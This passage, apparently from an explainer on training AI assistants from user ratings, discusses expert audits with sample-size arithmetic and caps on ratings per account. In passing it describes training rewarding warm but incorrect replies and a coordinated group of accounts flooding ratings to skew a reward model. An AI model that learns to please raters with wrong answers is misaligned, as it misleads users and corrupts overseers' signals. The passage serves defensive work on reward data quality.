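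The developer needs a separate helpfulness score, which usually means paying for expert judgments, and the method depends on the score's accuracy. If the scorer can't tell that a warm reply is wrong, the reply passes, and training encourages the assistant to produce more like it. Small scoring errors also matter near the minimum, because replies just below it receive much less reward than those just above it.

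### Expert audits

Developers can audit replies to check directly whether they are correct, which ratings don't do. For example, a technician at a shop that sells grinders could examine a random sample of the assistant's chats, including unrated ones, and check whether the lids it promised customers had shipped. The developer could then compare liked replies with all replies to the same kind of question to see whether filtering by rating favours correct ones.

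Small audits detect only large effects. In the earlier example, 70% of all replies and 65% of the filtered ones solved the problem. With 200 replies from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the technician could easily miss the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the technician would need roughly 1,400 replies from each group. Rare dangers are even harder to find. If one chat in 1,000 contains hazardous advice, an audit of 400 random chats will miss it two times out of three. The shop should also check every complaint and examine more chats on risky subjects, but keep the random sample separate so that its estimates stay unbiased.

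The main expense is experts' time, and even experts can't judge every example. Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed an annotator with expertise in code and mathematics, yet some examples were still outside their annotators' knowledge. They also found long replies too difficult for people to compare reliably side by side. Narrow questions are easier. Nie and colleagues consistently asked Meta's annotators whether a reply refused a request it should have answered, and whether it followed a repetitive template. Auditors would also know where to look if they had the customer's complaint. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they gave their automatic judge a checklist of what the user had wanted.

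### Limits on any one user

A developer can also limit how many ratings it counts from each account. In the earlier case, 50 people each rate 20 replies a week and so supply half of an assistant's 2,000 ratings. A weekly limit of two ratings per account would cut the group's share to about 9%, provided that few genuine users rate more than twice. The group would then need 500 accounts to supply half of the ratings again.

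Drawing ratings from more people may improve the reward model even without an attack. *WildReward* compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users, and the reward models trained on more users were consistently better. Meta limited each of its chatbot characters to 3% of the sampled conversations. This stops a few popular characters from dominating the data, but it doesn't limit how much any one user contributes.

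A cap on ratings per person discards ratings from conscientious people who rate often, and it requires the developer to link ratings to accounts, which some customers may not want. It also protects narrow topics less well than broad ones. On a topic with only five genuine ratings a week, ten people who each submit two insincere ratings still supply 80% of the total. The developer could require a minimum number of independent raters before using ratings on such topics.
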